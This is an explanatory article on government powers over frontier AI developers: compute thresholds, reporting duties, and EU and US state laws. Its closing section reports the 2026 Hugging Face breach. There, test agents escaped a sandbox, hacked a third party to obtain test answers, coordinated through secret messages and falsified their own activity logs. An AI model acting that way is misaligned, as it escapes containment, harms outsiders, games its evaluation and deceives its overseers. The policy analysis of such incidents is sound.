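# Government powers over frontier AI developers: which act before release and which only afterwards

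## The stages of a frontier model's life and what counts as a government control action

Governments have legal powers over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Officials can demand reports from a developer, set conditions on its sales, refuse it an export licence, order it to withdraw a product or fine it. Some of these are pre-release powers, which can delay or prevent a model from reaching anyone outside the company. Others are after-the-fact penalties, which an official or a court can impose only once the company has broken a duty or someone has suffered harm. The United States, the European Union and China have done the most to develop these powers. In June 2026, a US government order took two of Anthropic's models offline.

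Whether officials can use a power to stop a model depends largely on how far the model has spread beyond the developer's computers by the time they act.

### From training run to later updates

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), a study of security threats, lists more than a dozen steps in the life of an AI system, from defining the problem and collecting data to serving the finished model and monitoring it. It groups them into five phases: data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning, alignment and deployment. These phases help show where an attacker might strike, but they are less useful to a government, which mostly needs to know who can run the model. Deployment covers both a trial with ten partner firms and the publication of the model to the whole world, and an order that works in one case fails in the other.

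A model begins with a training run. Thousands of chips process text, images and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers usually start with pre-training on a very large amount of general data. They then use fine-tuning on smaller, more selective data, and reinforcement learning, in which ratings from people or another AI system steer the model's answers. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Lawmakers often use that count to decide which companies a law covers, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

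Developers use a model themselves long before they release it, and sometimes instead of releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them. Internal use is slightly broader because it includes the developer's own tests, in which staff look for dangerous abilities and attack the model's safeguards. According to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. The in-house model can differ from the public one in its configuration, its privileged access and the high stakes of its work, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Yet most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system externally,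 and a model used only in-house does not get the public scrutiny that exposes faults in released products.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* went further in April 2025, describing the governance of this stage as apparently absent and warning that competition might lead companies to cut back on releases and keep their best systems to themselves. The warning is still a forecast. A year later, however, Charnock and colleagues could name California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as sources of private periodic reports, so the description is out of date. These reports inform officials but do not by themselves stop the developer from using the model.

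Release begins when the developer lets anyone outside the company use the model. The developer often starts with a small group, such as selected customers or security firms that want to repair their software before attackers get similar tools. It knows who each of these users is and can close an account in minutes.

Public release extends access to anyone who signs up. People use the model through an app or through other companies' products, which connect to it through an API (application programming interface), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Either way, the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and users receive only answers. An order to switch the model off can therefore still work, but it can't undo what users have already done with the answers.

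Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can copy them, run the model and remove its safeguards through further training. A government can still punish the developer or make a website take the files down, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A released model also keeps changing. Developers retrain it, connect it to search engines and other tools, or let it act as an agent, a program that carries out a chain of steps on its own. An official who examined the model in March may find a rather different product under the same name in September. Not all models pass through these stages in order. A developer can keep one model in internal use permanently and publish the weights of another on the day outsiders first see it.

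### What a control action is

The term "control action" comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) set out the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Older methods look for the part that broke. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control, because many accidents happen even though every part works as designed. In 1999, for example, the software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander mistook a spurious signal from a sensor in the landing legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines. The spacecraft was still about 40 metres up, according to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas 2018), a guide to the analysis method that grew out of STAMP.

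In that method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the analyst draws a hierarchy of controllers, each with authority over the level below. Controllers send commands, called control actions, down the hierarchy and receive information, called feedback, from below. Leveson's diagram of a regulated industry has the legislature at the top, then regulators and courts, then company managers, then the people and machines that do the work. For AI, a government control action is an order, permission, refusal, demand or penalty by which a government changes what a developer does.

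*Engineering a Safer World* gives four conditions for controlling a system. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, be able to observe its state, and have a model of how it behaves. A government that already has a goal therefore needs authority, information and a way to act in time.

Influencing another party's behaviour counts as a control action only when it is done with authority over that party. Leveson and Thomas explain that air traffic controllers direct pilots, whereas a pilot who declares an emergency makes the controllers react without commanding them. Similarly, a developer's warning to a ministry is feedback, while the ministry's demand for such warnings is a control action. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in public administration, applying STPA to software that helps caseworkers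 in a Dutch city decide who may receive welfare benefits. The municipal ombudsman there has a mandate from the city council, so the municipality must cooperate with an investigation. Campaign groups have no such mandate and can only press those who do. The study had eight participants and concerned a program that applies written rules and is far simpler than a frontier model, so it supports using the vocabulary outside engineering more than it supports any conclusion about AI companies.

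A test report on a frontier model becomes outdated once the developer connects the model to new tools. Leveson describes a similar problem with heart pacemakers. Their designers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while someone programmed the device, so the safety analysis no longer held when doctors began using pacemakers in children.

Time is the hardest of the three for a government. Leveson writes that when safety depends on someone stepping in, detection, measurement, diagnosis and response must all finish before the loss occurs. Suppose an agency hears of a dangerous ability 10 days after the developer finds it, spends 20 days testing the model and needs another 15 to draft and serve an order. The order arrives on day 45, which is 15 days too late if the developer releases the model on day 30. Leveson notes that standards can take years to write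 or change, and that a common remedy for such delays is to give responsibility to people lower down who learn of trouble sooner. For frontier AI, those people are the developer's own staff. She also thinks it much better for company managers to take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in where they cannot or will not.

A control action can fail because the instruction never arrives or because the recipient ignores it, sometimes for good reason. Leveson therefore counts a sound order that nobody follows as a cause of accidents, separate from faults in the order itself.

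### Four ways a control action goes wrong

Leveson and Thomas sort those faults into four types. The regulatory examples here are invented.

- The official does not give the order. A minister may block any model that fails a biosecurity test. A model fails, the file lies on a desk through an election campaign, and the developer releases on schedule.
- The official gives the order when it does harm. A regulator suspends a model overnight because it can find flaws in software, while hospitals are in the middle of using it to repair theirs.
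- The order comes too early or too late. An agency forbids a developer to publish a model's weights two days after the developer has published them. Another agency bans a model halfway through training, and the finished version turns out to lack the ability that worried the agency.
- The order stops too soon or lasts too long. A 30-day suspension lapses before the developer has repaired the fault. Elsewhere a ban on exporting a model stays in place for years after foreign firms have given away its equal.

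Duration matters only for orders that continue, such as a suspension, and not for a single fine. An order can also fail or do harm because of its size or target. A fine worth an hour's revenue is too small to change a company's behavior, and a ban on one careful company may send its customers to a careless competitor.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but their claim concerns the form of an order, not what counts as harm. In STPA, the people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to avoid before the analysis starts. A security ministry, a developer and a hospital would draw up different lists, so officials who use the scheme must still make a political choice about which losses to include.

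They also say that a command can't be judged without its context. A command to brake, for example, is right when an aircraft is landing but dangerous during take-off. For a frontier model, much of the context is the stage of its life. An order to withdraw a model can have a strong effect while the weights are only on the developer's servers, but it has almost none after they are published.

### The legal forms that powers take

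A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. The other forms usually depend on a statute, because officials need legal authority for their orders.

An executive order is a written instruction from a president or governor to the officials under them. A US president can issue one in a day, and a successor can revoke it just as quickly. The order can bind a private company only to the extent that a statute or the Constitution already gives the president that power.

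In the US, a regulation is a detailed rule that an agency writes under a statute, normally after publishing a draft and considering public comments. This often takes a year or more. In the EU, a regulation is closer to a statute and applies directly in every member country. The EU's AI Act is a regulation in this sense.

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge can grant a temporary one within days, before any trial, and can punish disobedience as contempt of court. An agency and a developer can each seek an injunction against the other.

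A licence is permission to do what the law otherwise forbids, so if a model needs one before release and the agency never answers, the model stays unreleased. Under a power to suspend, the developer can release the model unless the agency acts. Leveson describes an old railway signal whose arm drops to "stop" under its own weight if the cable breaks, and calls this a passive control, one that keeps people safe by its presence. A licence requirement works the same way, but it also means that a slow agency delays harmless models.

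Any of these forms counts as a power in force only if an official could use it today. A bill binds nobody until it becomes law, and even then its duties may not start for a year or two. A developer can drop a voluntary promise whenever it wishes, unless a contract or some other law makes the promise binding. A threat made in one phone call from a minister may be enough to make a company delay a release, but that is influence rather than a power in force. If the company refuses, the government needs a power in force to compel it.

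### Five questions to ask of any power

An export rule, a privacy order and a fine can be compared by asking the same five questions about each. The table shows the answers for a hypothetical suspension power.

| Question | Answer for the invented power |
|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The minister for digital affairs, without a court |
| What triggers it? | A notice that the developer must file on the day of public release |
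| What can the holder order? | Suspension of the app and the API for up to 90 days |
| How fast? | Ten working days after the notice, because the developer has a right to a hearing |
| At which stage does it apply? | Public release; internal use and partner access fall outside it |

The minister can suspend a model for three months but cannot use that power to prevent its public release. The public has the model for at least two weeks before an order can take effect, and selected partners may have had it for months. If the developer publishes the weights on the day it files the notice, the minister can suspend only the developer's own copy.

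## Compute thresholds and other triggers that decide who is covered

A minister can use a suspension power only against a company that the law covers. Legislators who want to cover only frontier developers need a test that identifies them early enough for officials to act before release. In the EU, South Korea and three US states, that test starts with the amount of computation used to train a model.

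### Why laws count computation

Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer can estimate how much computation a model's training will use before anyone can test the model. According to recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, developers can do this because they have to reserve computing resources before training starts. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. The guidelines explain how the Commission will apply the Act but do not bind the courts. California's SB 53 similarly covers a company that has used or "intends to use" enough computing power to meet its threshold.

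Training computation combines a model's number of parameters (roughly, its weights) and its amount of training data in one number, because it is approximately proportional to the two multiplied together. Increasing either generally makes the model more capable. The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for capability, but the most suitable one at present.

A developer can work out the figure in two ways. One uses the hardware:

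C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of chips and L is the time in seconds. H is each chip's peak operations per second, and U is the share of that peak it achieves in practice. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

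The other method estimates compute from the model's design. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the total number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission applies this formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and gets about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula overestimates compute for the many recent models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

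The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is slightly over the EU's main threshold.

### Where each law draws the line

| Law | Training computation | Other conditions | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI model | Over 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | Generates language, or images or video from text | 2 August 2025 |
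| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (Article 51) | Over 10^25 FLOP | Developer can rebut the presumption; Commission can designate models below the line | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Same revenue test; exempts academic research at the state's universities | 1 January 2027 |
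| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | Registration from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Most advanced technology, with wide and serious risks | 22 January 2026 |

The Commission uses the lower EU figure to distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones, but a model above it is not automatically general-purpose. A model that only plays chess or transcribes speech would fall outside the category even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it.

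The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A developer can contest this when it notifies the Commission, using benchmark results, forecasts and details of the model's design. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while it waits for an answer. It cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a developer whose challenge fails this year might succeed in two years with a very similar model.

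The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists several criteria besides computation, including the number of business users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

The American states have no such flexibility. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and no official can bring in a model below that figure. If the model's developer and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, the developer is also a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the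 Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two figures. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three sets of definitions as materially identical.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computation, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra. An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, nine months before the Act was due to take effect.

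South Korea's Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. The decree also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and pose wide and serious risks to life, safety or basic rights, so a developer can exceed the threshold and still not be covered. The January 2025 US export rule on closed model weights also used 10^26 FLOP. China's filing duty has no compute threshold and applies to services offered to the public.

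### What goes into the total

Under the EU guidelines, a developer should count all the computation that contributes to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning as well as pre-training. It must also count the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model, unless that data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out computation spent on safety tests and on failed experiments that produced only lessons for its staff.

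Distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer distils a large model by training a small one to imitate it, and the small model can acquire much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The European Commission does not count the large model's training computation toward the small model's total. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model that it keeps in-house and another 4 × 10^24 to distil a small one for its customers. The small model is below the EU's threshold, although the Commission could still designate it. New York's original Act covered distilled models whose computation cost more than $5 million, but the amended text has no such clause.

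The three state laws count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Their definitions do not mention synthetic data.

In the EU, a company that modifies a model someone else has trained, called a downstream modifier, takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes exceeding this fraction as an indication that the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier can't find out the original total, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines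 for GPAI Models*. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 23 hours to perform a third of 10^25 FLOP. Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only its own changes and new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The original developer gets no such allowance. Any further training it does, before or after release, always counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. If a model starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer adds 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning a year later, the model crosses the EU threshold when it is already in public use.

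The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. Removing the safeguards from a published model takes very little computation, so a company that does only that would normally stay far below the threshold. California and New York also seem to exclude such a company, because a frontier developer there must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computing power.

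### The dispute over compute as a proxy

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 six months later. OpenAI does not publish how much computation it uses to train its models, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI appears to have relied more on reinforcement learning applied to a smaller model. Epoch expected the next generation to use more computation again. If the estimate is right, a threshold set between the two models' training totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

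Better algorithms have a similar effect, though more gradually. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 after about 27 months. The study used data up to 2023 and measured how well models predict text, so the pace may differ for dangerous skills such as finding flaws in software.

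A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each question or by connecting it to new tools, and neither adds to the training total. The computation used to answer questions is called inference, and no threshold in the table includes it. Reinforcement learning does count towards the total, but it may add more ability per operation than pre-training did when legislators chose their thresholds.

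A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as chips improve. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Many of those 200 will be well behind the best models of their time. The threshold can therefore cover mediocre models while missing a dangerous one trained with less compute.

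The computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds, as governments now use them, are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to capture.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) but defend a more limited use. They think officials should use a threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, then decide what a developer has to do based on tests of the model itself. On this view, a harmless model above the threshold takes up some of the developer's and officials' time, and the filter works as long as few dangerous models fall below it.

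The defence of compute thresholds fits the EU's law better than the American ones. EU officials can review a model above the threshold and exempt it, or decide to cover one below it. No one does this under the state laws. Covering a harmless model there imposes a fairly small burden, because the duties are mostly publishing and reporting. But a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside all three state laws. California's legislators knew this and wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

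The thresholds are also easier to change in the EU than in California. The Commission can change them or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers in the AI Act without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Revenue, spending and capability tests

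Under SB 53, the department should look for a definition that lets a company tell before training whether the law will cover it, uses a simple test, and allows outsiders to check the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria. Outsiders can estimate the computation used from a company's chips, but such estimates are rough, as the uncertainty over GPT-5 shows.

Revenue is a simpler trigger, and accountants already check it. It spares small firms the heavier duties they could not afford, but it is not a measure of the model's capabilities. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train the most capable model in the world and stay out of the "large" category, unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue. The category also applies with a delay, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer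 only in January 2027.

A threshold based on spending on computation would cover that laboratory. New York's first version relied on one, and a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from SB 315, would cover any model whose computation cost more than $100 million. However, the cost of the same training run depends on chip prices at the time and on whether the developer owns or rents the chips. Officials would need rules for valuing a company's own chips, and the amount of computation needed to reach the threshold would rise as prices fell.

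A capability test most closely measures what legislators care about. The Commission has left open using benchmarks to decide what counts as a general-purpose model, and US Executive Order 14409 already uses a classified cyber benchmark to define covered frontier models. But a developer doesn't have the result when planning a training run, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities.

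## Duties to report to the government

Officials cannot act on a model they do not know about, and before release only the developer knows when a training run starts or what its tests have found. California and the European Union therefore require frontier developers to report to them, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The US federal government imposed a similar duty for just under 15 months and then dropped it.

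### The federal duty that lapsed

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The Act, passed in 1950, lets presidents steer industry towards defence needs. Section 705 allows the government to require information from companies, and the department had long used it to survey suppliers of military goods.

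The order applied this power to any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. These companies had to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they were protected, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

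In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Every quarter, a developer would tell the bureau about any covered training run it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer them.

The bureau never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation left section 705 unchanged, so a president could make the same demand again while the Act remains in force. In his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, Trump instead asked companies to join a voluntary review.

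The proposed rule would have given officials notice before training began. None of the state laws that followed requires notice of a particular training run.

### What California receives

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights as well as released models.

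The company is legally bound to follow its framework, which would otherwise be a voluntary promise. But no official approves the framework, and the company has 30 days to publish any major change and its reasons. It could weaken a safeguard on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and explain the change on 1 July.

The developer must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it, with no waiting period between the two. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside testers took part. The system card that developers usually publish with a new model is enough if it contains this information. The duty begins when selected customers get the model, but not when the developer gives outsiders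 temporary access mainly for testing.

Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. An earlier draft of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 doesn't set minimum standards for the assessments, so the summaries may contain little if a developer does little assessment.

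The last duty, which applies to every frontier developer, is to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. AGORA's copy of the law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
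- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

### Faster reports and outside audits in New York and Illinois

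New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this, including the four kinds of incident. Both newer laws give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by waiting to finish its investigation.

New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can make detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers need its agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months, whereas in California they only have to tell the state which schedule they have chosen.

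The RAISE Act also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. According to the text from the New York State Senate, the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the developer renews it every two years. This works more like registration than a licence, because the company does not have to describe any model or show that one is safe. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), failing to file costs $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company large enough to be covered.

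The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the engrossed bill, the version the Senate sent to the House, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general.

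The audit partly closes the main gap in California's system, where officials mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A yearly audit may also come months after the release of a model that should have failed.

According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the president threatened in a December 2025 executive order to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. Several states narrowed their laws, but the order did not stop these three states' laws. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft bill that would make the three states' system federal law.

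### Earlier notice in the European Union

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training starts.

Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, starts in April, and plans to release the model in the EU and California in September. The Commission should be notified by 15 March, more than five months before release. In California, the first document the company must publish about that particular model is due on release day, although the emergency office might read about it earlier in a summary on internal use. The EU notice contains little, however, because the developer has to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold and has no test results to send before training.

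Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that signs prepares a safety and security model report, which describes the model's risks, the tests and the safeguards, and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company should normally send the report by the time it places the model on the market. If it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report, it can deliver the full one up to 15 working days late. The Commission can also demand further information.

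The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

| Law | Earliest guaranteed notice of a new model | Deadline for most incident reports | Who receives them |
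|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Transparency report, by release | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Transparency report, by release | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency report, by release | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency agency and attorney general |
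| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Two weeks after meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### What officials can do with a report

California's emergency office must review incident reports from developers and can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 gives the office no power to delay a release or suspend a model, and a developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty only afterwards.

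Forwarding a report may be the most useful thing California's office can do. The federal government made Anthropic take two models offline in June 2026, so a warning to federal officials could lead to an order that no Californian official could give under SB 53. But the forwarding clause covers incident reports and employee complaints, and does not mention the summaries on internal use, which may contain the earliest signs of danger in an unreleased model. New York's office can forward both incident reports and summaries.

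In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to produce evidence. They argue that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed, and that reports from developers help them choose better. They also want California to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. This is a good case for using reports as a basis for future laws, but it is less helpful to an official worried about a model due for release next week.

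Outsiders also can't easily check whether the system works, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, but with the details combined and the companies' names removed.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents reached the internet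 through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted internally. They then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and later found that about 1,200 agents had used a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

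Only California's law, of the three state laws, was in force. It did not yet require a transparency report for the model, because OpenAI hadn't deployed it. If OpenAI had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, the company's framework had to cover the model's internal use, and OpenAI had to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Neither duty required OpenAI to describe the breach.

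Of the reporting duties, the incident report seemed most likely to apply to the breach. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, first published by Lawfare in the same month, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the breach with each kind of incident in the law. Three kinds require actual harm, from bodily injury to mass death or vast damage, and they concluded that none of these applied. The remaining kind involves deception, with an exception for tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, so the exception probably did not apply, but it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought it hardest to show that the breach demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, because it had injured no one and cost little.

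Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told a state assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which removes much of the doubt about deception. SB 53 also lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. The state can still argue that a small theft of test answers is little evidence about the risk of an event that kills 50 people or costs $1 billion. That reading is defensible, but METR's findings made it harder to defend. In September a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

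The public can't tell whether OpenAI sent California a report anyway, because the law keeps such reports confidential. In its account, OpenAI mentions notifying the owners of affected services and a review by its internal safety committees. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The EU's rules fit the event better, because the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI signed it in 2025. It is less certain that the rules applied to a model OpenAI had not yet placed on the market. EU officials also keep such reports confidential.

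New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would have made no difference, because both states use California's definition of an incident. Legislators had considered wider definitions. The Californian committee's analysis lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. The New York State Senate's text of the first version of the RAISE Act covered a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The breach would have fitted that wording more easily, although lawyers could still have argued about the evidence.

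Even if a report had been mandatory, California would have learned less from it than OpenAI told the public. The developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know, such as how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. They propose giving agencies the power to investigate and to update the list of reportable events, which they say should include unexpected results that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full report afterwards.

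Without such powers, the developer decides what outsiders learn. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. But OpenAI published its own technical report showing that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

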